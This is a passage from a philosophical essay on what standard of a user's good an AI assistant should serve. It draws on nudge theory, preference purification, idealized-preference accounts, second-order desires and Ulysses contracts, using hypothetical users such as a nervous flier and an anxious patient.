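Supplying information may not be enough, though. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. They compared what people would pay for two equivalent investments. In one, 10 dollars grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days. The other pays 24 dollars after 15 days, which is the same amount after rounding. A person who understands compound interest should pay about the same for both, so the gap between the two prices measures the harm done by misunderstanding.

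The lesson taught people a lot about compound interest, and they became willing to pay more for the investment they had probably been undervaluing, but overall their decisions were no better. They had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and raised their offers indiscriminately. If Ben books a flight after a cheerful message about how safe flying is, the booking alone won't show whether he understood the risks better or just responded to the cheerfulness.

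### Better off by whose judgment

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a looser standard. They recommended arranging choices to steer people without removing any options, with the aim of making them better off "as judged by themselves". This standard seems to fit an assistant well, since it lets users judge whether they are better off.

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) says the title phrase is somewhat ambiguous and distinguishes three kinds of case. Some people already have a clear preference and need help satisfying it, like a driver who knows the destination but needs directions. Others have a self-control problem and need help overcoming it. Still others would be content with either of two outcomes, or have later preferences that depend on which way someone nudged them.

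Ben could easily be one of these people. He may be grateful if the agent persuades him to fly and the flight goes well, but he may be just as grateful if it books the drive without comment and he enjoys the scenery. Both bookings pass the test, so the test doesn't help the agent choose between them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's concern that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because the experience it led to has changed what they care about.

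Sugden (2016) makes a more basic objection, which he defended the following year in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*. He argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of the phrase. One reading covers many nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The other makes it more plausible that people want to make the choices in question, but covers far fewer cases. For Ben, it matters a great deal whether he has said he would like help getting onto a plane or someone else has concluded that he would say so if he reasoned better.

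In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) offers a working presumption instead of a definition. Outsiders should presume that people know best what will make their own lives go well, as long as those people have enough information and behavioural biases aren't affecting them too much. Outsiders can set the presumption aside if a choice would make someone's life go much worse, for example by leading to an early death with too little in return.

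Sunstein doubts that Bernheim's direct judgments can matter much in practice. Norma may want an apple because she wants a good snack, and the snack because she wants a good afternoon. If only the wish for a good life counts as direct, almost every real decision is about means and is open to correction. Ben's decision is certainly one of these, since he cares about neither aircraft nor cars for their own sake.

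The presumption permits more intervention than Bernheim's rule, because a bias can count against a choice even when the person has understood everything. It also applies to people with too little fear. One of Sunstein's examples is a healthy man in his thirties who isn't worried during a pandemic and takes no precautions, perhaps out of unrealistic optimism. But an assistant that follows the presumption needs a way to recognise a bias, and it will sometimes mistake an unusual preference for one.

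### The inner rational agent

Much of this work relies on the idea of *preference purification*. An economist takes a person's inconsistent choices, attributes some of the inconsistency to reasoning errors, and tries to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those errors. The economist then uses these purified preferences as the measure of the person's welfare.

Infante and colleagues argue that the method depends on a strange picture of people. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they break it down into four features:

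1. It applies where choices depend on something with little or no apparent relevance to a person's interests, such as the position of food on a counter.
2. It measures welfare by the preferences that the person would reveal without errors due to limited attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. Those preferences express the person's own judgments. They don't simply track an outside fact, such as wealth or health.
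4. They don't vary with the context.

The second and third features base the standard on the person's own reasoning, and the fourth requires that reasoning to give the same ranking in every context. So the method assumes that everyone has the capacity to form stable, consistent preferences, even if their behaviour never shows it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the *inner rational agent* and picture it as trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They accuse economists only of proceeding as if this agent existed, not of believing that it does.

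They argue that psychology gives no reason to expect one. Prominence attracts attention, and attention affects how much weight people give to taste or health, which is enough to explain why they choose whichever food is more prominent. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation. Economists also haven't described the error-free reasoning that is supposed to produce stable preferences, only listed the errors it would avoid.

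Even perfect reasoning might not settle which choice is better for a person. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may find no fact or rule of logic that determines how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but it would be arbitrary, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had held it all along.

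A SuperReasoner with Ben's feelings would know the accident rates for planes and cars and exactly how unpleasant the flight would be, and he would have the willpower to board. He would still have to decide how many hours of terror he would accept to avoid a small extra risk of death, and he might answer differently on different days without reasoning badly on any of them. An assistant that told Ben he "really" wanted to fly might be describing a preference he doesn't have in any mood.

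This argument doesn't rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because prices rank the options regardless of anyone's state of mind. Likewise, an assistant can accept their argument and still correct Ben if he has the accident rates backwards. The argument applies when the assistant goes on to work out what he would want if he knew all the facts.

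The argument is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel than against other economists. Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification, since it discards choices people made when their reasoning was impaired. But the approach doesn't require the remaining choices to agree, and it leaves two options unranked when those choices conflict.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a more ambitious method, which can mistake a strong reaction to risk for an error. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor would fit a psychological model to the answers, remove the parts of the model that depart from the standard theory of rational choice, and use the corrected model to decide. If the patient had reacted to a 1 per cent risk as strongly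 as the theory would allow for a 5 per cent risk, the doctor would use 1 per cent. But the survey had told the patient the odds, as Infante and colleagues point out, so the patient may have reacted strongly without misjudging the risk.

They can accept such a model as a way to tidy messy data so that the doctor can decide. An agent that has to trade for Chen while he can't be reached might need something similar. But that wouldn't entitle its developers to claim they had discovered what Chen truly wants.

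### Hausman's reply and a later defence

Infante and colleagues had criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman's work as well as the economists'. Hausman replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without assuming he has an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can reasonably say that he would rather eat the fruit, judging by what matters most to Joe himself.

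Infante and colleagues reply by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets eating the cake, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. If asked which situation brings out his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time. To say that Joe is right at the mirror and wrong in the cafeteria, Hausman would have to assume a capacity for correct weighing, an assumption he says he doesn't need.

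This is a good answer to the example as they retell it, but real people aren't always so evenly divided. If Ben has told an assistant in ten different moods that he hates missing his sister's birthdays, and has defended the drive only while looking at a booking page, the assistant has some evidence about what matters to him and could remind him of what he said. The evidence is much weaker if the assistant has only heard from him on quiet Sundays.

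Hausman himself later criticised the use of purified preferences as the standard for nudges, saying that it is inconsistent with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their alternatives (*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, 2022).

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification against Infante and colleagues. Beck argues that they treat rationality as a process in the mind, when it can also be a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together, which is called *structural rationality*. For example, a person is irrational in this sense if they intend to reach a goal, believe that a certain step is necessary and know that the step is up to them, but don't intend to take it. On Beck's account, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes fit together but otherwise differed as little as possible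 from their actual ones. This doesn't assume that a coherent version of the person exists inside them.

Suppose Ben intends to travel in the safest way, believes that flying is safest and knows that he could fly, but intends to drive. He could remove the conflict by intending to fly instead, or by giving up his intention to travel in the safest way. Beck recognises that either change would work, and suggests choosing between them using widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as that health usually matters. He can use these beliefs because, following Hausman and Michael McPherson, he treats preferences as evidence about welfare. If welfare were only the satisfaction of preferences, there would be no other evidence to consult.

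Beck's account answers the charge that purification needs an inner agent, but it may not help much with fear. If Ben believes that planes crash all the time and wants to survive, his plan to drive fits his other attitudes. Beck can still correct him, because the view of welfare Beck adopts also requires preferences to rest on the relevant facts, but that correction comes from the factual requirement rather than from how well Ben's attitudes fit together. And if Ben wants both to be safe and to avoid terror, with no fixed way to weigh one against the other, either flying or driving can fit his attitudes. An assistant could use the account to point out a conflict to Ben ("you said you wanted the safest way to get there") and ask which part he would like to change.

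### Protecting opportunity

Sugden would rather stop looking for the right preferences. In 2004, he proposed an *opportunity criterion* for judging an arrangement by whether people can get what they might want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are inconsistent over time. Infante and colleagues recommend it as a way to respect choices without referring to any preferences behind them. They compare citizens to clients and public officials to the clients' agents. Clients who know that their choices vary with the context may still want their agents to respect those choices.

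The comparison suits an assistant even better than a government, since the assistant really is working for the user. Ben's agent would find the flights, trains and routes he could take, give the prices and book whichever he asked for, and Chen's agent would sell. If Ben wanted to fly the next time, his agent would book that too, without treating either request as the one that showed his real wishes. It could tell him about a train he hadn't heard of, because that gives him another option.

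The criterion is less helpful when a habit harms the person who has it. Ana can ask about her mole every night and can stop whenever she likes, so she doesn't appear to lack any opportunity. But if each answer makes it harder not to ask again the next night, she may be worse off in a way that a list of her options doesn't show.

An assistant also can't avoid influencing the choices it is supposed to respect. Thaler and Sunstein made this point about the manager of a cafeteria, who has to put something at the front of the counter. Ben's agent has to list one journey first, and it has to decide whether to mention the accident rates before or after the price. If the order affects his choice when he is afraid, the agent still has to decide how to present the options, even if it gives him the full list. It could put the train first because Ben prefers it to the drive whether he is calm or afraid,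 but then it would be consulting his preferences after all.

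## What the person would want if calm and informed

Ben wants to drive when he is afraid and to fly when he is calm, so an agent that consults his preferences still has to choose between them. Many philosophers would look instead to what he would want under better conditions, which may be a preference he has never shown. Henry Sidgwick considered an early form of this idea in 1874. On this view, what is good for someone is what they would want if they could accurately foresee where each course of action would lead, including how it would feel.

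An *idealized preference* is what a person would want, or would want for their actual self, under better conditions, such as being calm and fully informed. It is similar to what economists call a purified preference, which they get by correcting observed choices, but philosophers often imagine a much-changed person instead. They disagree about how to treat the person's fear when imagining this change.

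### Harsanyi's calm chooser and Brandt's therapy

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their *true preferences*. The preferences they show may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. In a review of such theories on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author quote a definition of true preferences as those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

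Fear is relevant to the last condition. The best state of mind for Ben is probably calm, but a little alarm may help Dina if it keeps her thinking about who knows her new address. The definition also doesn't specify how long the good state of mind lasts. If Ben is calm only while he chooses, he still has to take into account that he will be terrified on the plane, and he may choose to drive. If he imagines himself staying calm in the air, he will almost certainly choose to fly.

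Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a procedure called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which is different from the cognitive therapy offered in clinics. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible, at the moments when they bear on the desire. The desire is rational if it would survive this and irrational if it wouldn't. Brandt ruled out rewards, moralising, the influence of a respected therapist and artificial relaxation, because he wanted any change to come from the facts alone. So he doesn't require the person to be calm, and any calm they reach must come from picturing the facts.

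Suppose every evening for a month, and again whenever he opens a booking page, Ben pictures an ordinary flight from the gate to the baggage hall, and then a day's drive among lorries on the motorway. If his fear fades and he would now rather fly, his wish to drive was irrational by Brandt's test. Brandt thought people acquire some desires by generalising from untypical examples, and Ben may have acquired his fear this way, from the crashes he has seen on the news.

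If the fear is just as strong at the end of the month, his wish to drive passes the test, but perhaps for a poor reason. A desire can persist because the facts support it or because it is too entrenched for facts to change. People with phobias, for example, often know that the thing they fear is safe.

The procedure might also remove too much. If repetition can weaken a fear that began by association, it can perhaps also weaken many likings that began the same way. Brandt himself mentioned Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this answer fails because what would "actually" happen in a therapy nobody undergoes is still hypothetical. The objection seems too strong in Ben's case, since he could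 try the procedure for a month and report the result. It is fairer when applied to an assistant that has only four messages from him and has to predict the result.

Brandt limited the facts to those available at the time, roughly the science and public evidence of the person's day. Without this limit, Chen would know next month's share prices. He would then have a definite preference about selling, but it would be no use to an agent that doesn't know those prices. Under Brandt's limit, Chen would picture past crashes, with their fast and slow recoveries, and the years in which he will need the money.

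### Railton's adviser

A fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. In an example from crazy88 and the co-author, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but their fully informed self would already know them and wouldn't look them up. If what is good for someone were simply what their informed self wants, looking up the times would do them no good. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*. The theory tests what is true of a person by imagining conditions that would change it. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) discusses a theory that the philosopher Peter Railton designed to avoid this mistake.

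Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton calls the resulting person A+. He is concerned with what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, not with what A+ wants for himself.

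Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which Lonnie can't tell from how he feels, and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear liquids instead, even knowing how little he would enjoy them.

Ben-Plus knows exactly how safe planes are and may well have lost his fear of them, so he would fly if he were travelling himself. But he is advising Ben, who would board with his phobia intact. Suppose, for illustration, that speed and safety make the flight 10 points better than the drive, but that Ben's terror on board and the sleepless week beforehand make it 15 points worse. Flying would then leave a calm Ben 10 points better off than driving, but would leave the phobic Ben 5 points worse off. A calm Ben would therefore fly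 himself but book the drive for the phobic Ben. An agent that booked Ben a flight because he would want it if he were calm would be ignoring the fear he would actually feel.

Ben-Plus can also recommend options nobody has asked about. If a course for nervous fliers would rid Ben of his fear but lose him 20 points in money and misery, he would make up the loss after two trips. Ben-Plus might then recommend driving this week and taking the course before the next trip. Railton allows for this because he counts both Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones among the relevant facts.

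On Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. This helps an assistant, which can't interview Ben-Plus but can ask Ben about the facts Ben-Plus would use, such as how bad the last flight was, how long the panic lasted after take-off, and whether he has ever tried treatment.

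In AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*, as a goal for an extremely capable AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and would follow those wishes where they converged. In a comment on the review by crazy88 and the co-author, Yudkowsky illustrates the basic step with a person about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. The AI models how the person decides, replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and reruns the decision, finding that the person would want water. This step would correct Ben's beliefs about crashes, but not a fear that persists when he has the figures right. Yudkowsky expects that getting coherent advice from an accurate model of a messy human being will be difficult.

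### Could one mind compare the options?

Ben-Plus has to know what each option would be like to live through. In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single mind could have this knowledge for every life open to a person. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls one of his examples, which concerns all the first kisses someone might have had. An adviser who has sampled several can no longer experience the next as a first kiss.

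Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, and Sobel thought the process might drive the adviser mad. Even if it didn't, the adviser's views would change over time, so the advice given one year might contradict the advice given the next. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to perfection might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. In Ben's case, a milder form of this problem is that the adviser might have no patience with his refusal to fly.

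In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) reports two objections Rosati makes about the adviser's character. First, the adviser may need feelings that the actual person lacks in order to understand all the options, and the person may then not care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate, for example, doesn't have to order the pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would choose. Second, to appreciate very different lives from the inside, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality left with which to prefer one of them.

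Norlin replies that these arguments count only against advisers who know everything about the options. They may not apply to an adviser who knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Ana might meet that standard on a good morning.

Rosati also argues that such theories identify people with their current motives, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among those motives. If Ben wants to be someone who turns up for his sister's birthdays, Ben-Plus can take that into account.

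Another solution, suggested by crazy88 and the co-author, is to replace the single adviser with many simulated versions of the person, from different times and with different histories, who vote and bargain. They think this "parliament", a model they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoids all of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. It can still make mistakes, because none of its members has lived every life. They accept this because they want a way for an AI to estimate what is good for someone, whereas Railton needs a definition that is right in every case.

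The worry that one mind can't fairly compare both options hardly matters for a single trip. Ben has flown before and has driven often, and a fair memory of each is enough to compare them. The worry would matter much more if he were deciding whether to take a job that meant flying every week, because a few years of that might change him in ways he can't now imagine.

### A number, a chart or a film

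David Velleman found a different problem with Brandt's test in 1988 that affects small decisions too. A person can take in the same fact as a sentence, a diagram or a film, and each form may move them differently. Brandt asked for an ideally vivid picture of the facts, but Velleman saw no reason to think that any one way of picturing them is ideal.

Ben might read the risk of dying on a flight as a number, or see it on a chart as a bar too short to make out next to the bar for driving. If he instead watched a reconstruction of a crash, he might never fly again, even if the film were accurate. A film of a motorway pile-up might persuade him to fly, but only by making him afraid of driving instead.

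An assistant can fix some of this fairly easily by describing the flight and the drive in the same way and by not illustrating a typical journey with a very unusual one. If Ben still wants to fly after reading the figures, looking at the chart and talking it over, it hardly matters which of these was the ideal way to inform him. But if he chooses the flight after seeing the chart and the drive after reading an equally fair description, there may be no single thing he would want if informed. His choice would then depend on the format the assistant used, and the assistant would be wrong to tell him that the facts had settled it.

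### Why correct people's desires at all?

In a 2005 article, David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good for people should idealize those desires. We have a reason to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Likewise, if Ben's desires make things good for him, his actual desires ought to be enough. Someone who insists on correcting them first seems to have an independent idea of what is good for Ben and to be adjusting the procedure to match it.

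Sobel, who had attacked full-information theories in the 1990s, defends idealization against this objection. He argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would have. If her picture were corrected, her desire would be about the actual marriage.

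The procedure also doesn't have to be rigged. Sobel compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, check that the taster is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same flavour every time. They can do all this without knowing which flavour will win.

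This is a good defence of "informed", but a weaker one of "calm". Fear that makes Ben picture a flight quite unlike a real one works like the toothpaste, so there is reason to remove it before he chooses. But the fear he will feel in the air is more like his palate, and a test that removed it wouldn't show what the flight would be like for him. The "calm" condition needs a separate argument, for instance that Ben can't take in the facts about the motorway while he is panicking.

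### Who chooses the better conditions?

Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, was drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, but he came to doubt that this could provide an authoritative standard. One of his worries is circularity, because someone has to choose which conditions count as ideal, and the facts about the world don't settle that choice. He asks why a person's calm judgments should count for more than their heated ones.

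Ben's own opinion of the best conditions doesn't settle the question, because it changes with his state of mind. When he is calm, he thinks people should make decisions calmly, but when he is frightened, he thinks calm people miss warning signs. To ask which conditions an idealized Ben would choose, we first have to know how to idealize him. Even if the idealized Ben approved of the procedure we used, that wouldn't justify it, because many bad procedures would pass that test too. For example, a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

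A second worry is *indeterminacy*. Carlsmith points out that a version of himself with all the facts would need a mind vastly larger than any human's, and might care about things the actual Carlsmith couldn't understand. There could also be many such versions, depending on what each learned first. Ben might read a stack of accident reports and then take a course for nervous fliers, or do the two in reverse order. He would learn the same facts either way, but he could end up flying cheerfully in one case and refusing to fly in the other.

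Carlsmith's third worry is that people who treat their idealized self as an authority become passive. They keep trying to find out what they want when at some point they have to decide. It would be interesting for Ben to learn for certain that his idealized self would fly, but he could still say that he isn't that man and go by car.

Carlsmith still thinks people can imagine wiser versions of themselves, treat them as advisers, and decide how far to trust each one. Those versions may disagree about a great deal and still agree that some choices are mistakes. Nearly every sensible version of Ben would oppose driving through the night without sleep to avoid a two-hour flight, even if they disagreed about whether he should fly or drive in daylight. An assistant could reasonably warn him about the night drive on that basis.

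### One correction at a time

Many of these difficulties get worse the more the imagined person differs from the actual one. Railton observes in a footnote that we often know how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton suggests that a long series of such small changes might lead to A+, provided their order makes no difference to the result, which he admits is a big "if".

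A more modest approach is to correct one specific defect, such as a false belief or a slip in reasoning, and then see what the person wants. This is done only after checking that the person accepts the standard by which it counts as a defect. The approach doesn't require anyone to describe a perfect chooser, and it lets the actual person judge the correction.

Asking what Ana would want if calm and informed works well in the mole case. She went to a doctor because she thinks a doctor who has examined a mole can judge it better than she can. At midnight she treats her dread as evidence that something is wrong, which is a mistake by her own standard. If she stopped doing that, she would probably want to go to sleep and have little interest in a thirtieth opinion. She needn't be fearless or know everything to reach this state. She may be in it by breakfast, when an assistant could ask what she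 would like it to do the next time she writes at midnight. If the mole has changed since the appointment, by the same standard she should see the doctor again.

The approach depends on which standards Ana really accepts, though. She might say that nobody should rest until they are certain they are well. The doctor's finding isn't certain, so by that standard she has made no mistake. But she presumably eats in restaurants and crosses roads without being certain that she will survive, and if someone points this out, she may agree that she doesn't hold the standard. If she demanded certainty everywhere, this approach couldn't help her, however much she was suffering.

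Lifelong caution is a harder case. Edith, a hypothetical seventy-year-old, keeps her savings in government bonds, buys insurance for day trips, checks the stove twice, and likes her grown-up children to phone when they get home. Friends leave their spare keys with her. Her caution may have started with childhood anxiety, but it is now closely tied to much of what she cares about, including security, keeping her word and being dependable.

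If we idealized Edith by first removing her fear, she might sell the bonds, let the insurance lapse and lose the spare keys. It is hard to see why the real Edith should care what this fearless version wants, which is Rosati's point about the chocolate pie. Edith's fear helped to form what she wants, whereas Ben's fear of flying is about one thing and gets in the way of other things he wants, so he could lose it and still be recognisably Ben.

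Under the modest approach, an assistant would look for an error that Edith would recognise. She may think burglaries are far more common in her street than they are, and the police figures might persuade her to stop using the second lock. Or she might look at the figures and say she will keep using it because it only takes four seconds. Nothing she believes counts against that answer, so the assistant has nothing more to correct.

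Small corrections can still add up. An assistant might show Edith one month that insuring day trips is poor value, the next that her bonds barely keep pace with inflation, and later that her children get home safely whether or not they phone. She might accept every point and, a year later, be richer, calmer and rather careless. By then she would not be quite the same person who approved the first correction. The assistant could tell her at the start where the whole series was likely to lead, but she might well refuse to begin, partly out of caution.

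This approach also does not change values that fear produced long ago if they no longer conflict with the person's other beliefs. If Ben really has stopped wanting to see Japan after twenty years without flying, correcting his beliefs about air safety won't make him want to go again. An assistant could still show him pictures of Kyoto and see whether he is interested.

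## Which desires a person endorses, and instructions given in advance

Ana already wishes she could stop asking her nightly question, so we don't have to imagine what she would think if she were calmer or better informed to know that she disapproves of it. Some philosophers think that a wish like this, about another wish, shows which of a person's conflicting desires are really theirs.

### Wanting to want

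In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something, from *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not to have a particular desire. He was most interested in *second-order volitions*, a stronger kind of second-order desire in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act.

He illustrated the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it. Ana's wish could also be only about what she feels. If she writes "I wish I didn't need to ask you this", she may want to be rid of the dread but still want an answer while it lasts. Or she may want not to act on the dread even while she feels it. Only the second wish counts against answering her, so the assistant may have to ask which she means.

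Frankfurt compared three addicts. The first hates his addiction and sides with his desire to abstain, so the craving that defeats him is in a sense not his own. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. If Ana wants her wish to leave the mole alone to win out, she resembles the first addict.

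Femi, another hypothetical user, resembles the third. Her doctor has also found a mole harmless, and she types the same question as Ana every night. But Femi's mother died of a skin cancer that a doctor had dismissed, and Femi approves of her own fear because she thinks it keeps her alive.

A person *endorses* a desire when, on reflection, they approve of having it and acting on it. Femi endorses her desire to ask and Ana doesn't, so an assistant that deferred only to endorsed desires would answer Femi and not Ana, even though their messages are the same. This respects a real difference between them. But Femi endorses her desire because she believes that asking every night makes her safer, and the assistant can question that belief. A second doctor and a monthly comparison with a dated photograph would probably protect her better. If she agreed and still wanted to ask, perhaps because worrying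 feels like loyalty to her mother, the assistant would have no mistake left to correct.

### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that a desire gains no authority from being about another desire. A second-order volition is still a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. Ana might not care whether her wish to stop prevails, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, arguing that a person can identify so decisively with one desire that no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary because it rules out further questions without explaining what makes that desire the person's own.

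Suppose Ana wishes she could stop only because her brother calls her a hypochondriac and she is ashamed. Watson notes that upbringing can leave people with an aversion to divorce, or to moving away from their family, that they can't justify to themselves. Ana's wish to stop may be like that. If so, it would be no better a guide to what she cares about than her dread is, even though it is a second-order desire.

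Watson prefers to distinguish desiring from valuing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing anything good in doing it. On his account, people's values are the principles and ends they would say make up a good and defensible life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. He also thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which desire they would like to act on. An assistant could follow him by asking Ana whether she thinks another answer tonight is worth having.

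Ana's reply may depend on when she is asked. Watson recognises that a desire can temporarily influence what someone judges to be good, so at midnight she may sincerely think that asking is the responsible thing to do. He accepts that this makes a person's values hard to identify. Appealing to what the person judges when calm doesn't remove the difficulty, because it leaves Carlsmith's question about calm and heated judgments unanswered.

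### Armstrong's weighted preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gave preferences about preferences, or *meta-preferences*, a definite but limited role. He wants an AI to build up a person's values from *partial preferences*. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within the person's own mental picture of the world. For example, someone may not want to walk down an alley because they fear being mugged. The AI could find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, since a long conversation might create the preferences it was meant to discover. It would estimate how strongly the person holds each one, group similar ones, extend them to new situations and add them up according to their weights.

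In Armstrong's scheme, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. He contrasts the fear of touching fire, which people are glad to have, with a fear of flying that someone would rather lose. But a weak meta-preference needn't override a strong desire. In a hypothetical case, Ana's wish for an answer has a weight of 8 and her wish to go to sleep has a weight of 5. If her wish to stop asking is strong enough to halve the first weight to 4, her wish to sleep outweighs her wish for an answer. If it lowers the first weight by only a quarter, to 6, the AI should answer. Armstrong can therefore accept much of Watson's objection, because he gives higher-order desires no automatic authority.

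*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a reply on the same forum, objects that the rules people give for reasoning about their preferences would often be disastrous if an AI followed them. On a good morning, Ana might say "ignore whatever I want when I'm frightened", and an AI that gave this rule great weight could ignore her when the mole began to bleed. Armstrong's defence is that the AI would use all her preferences, including those that count against such a result, such as her strong desire to stay alive. That helps only if the AI weights her preferences roughly correctly, and her rule is itself an instruction about how to weight them.

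*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader objection that theories based on preferences, even those that add meta-preferences, have to borrow norms from elsewhere to decide which preferences count. Armstrong largely concedes this about his own method, which he says constructs a person's values from a few arbitrary choices rather than discovering them. One such choice is the period over which the AI collects preferences. A short period gives momentary urges too much influence, and a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. An AI that collected Ana's preferences only on one night at midnight would find that she wants an answer, but over a whole week it might find that she wants to stop asking.

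### When two selves take turns

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) described people who try to frustrate their own later wishes as behaving as if two selves took turns in command. For example, someone might ask for a hotel room without a television because they know they will want to watch the late film. This differs from planning for an ordinary change of mood, such as booking a ski holiday in summer to satisfy the wishes one will have in winter.

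Schelling begins with Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what they are doing and begs them not to. Schelling expects us to side with the sailors, and notes that Ahab shows no sign of resenting them afterwards. Schelling also thinks that when a friend has asked us in advance to keep them from driving drunk, we usually feel obliged to the friend's sober self, who will want an explanation the next day.

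He doubts his own impartiality, though. He believes that the self who sets the alarm clock appreciates how unpleasant getting up will be, but he adds that he writes only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed has no say.

A person can also give a binding instruction while frightened. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, whose fear of fat has grown into something like a phobia, so other people no longer sympathise with their self-restraint. At the worst point of the crash, Chen might similarly forbid his agent ever to buy shares again, whatever he says later.

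### Patients who want to bind themselves

Psychiatry has a formal version of such instructions, called a *self-binding directive* or *Ulysses contract*, in which people tell clinicians while they are well to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. As *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* retells the story, his order included a condition for his release, because he told the crew to ignore his pleas only until the ship had passed the Sirens' shores.

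People with bipolar disorder often have periods of good health between episodes of mania or depression, so they can write a directive from experience. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 932 of them through the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. Most (88 per cent) wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64 per cent had not done so.

The same survey asked whether it was a good idea for a plan to apply even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that 77 per cent thought so and 10 per cent did not. The paper analyses the reasons given by 565 respondents, of whom 463 were in favour. Of those 463, 89 per cent wrote that illness distorts their thinking, and only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits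 such as reducing risk. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking was still valid when they were unwell. One described being happy and productive when manic. About half raised practical problems, for example that they might have changed their mind without updating the plan.

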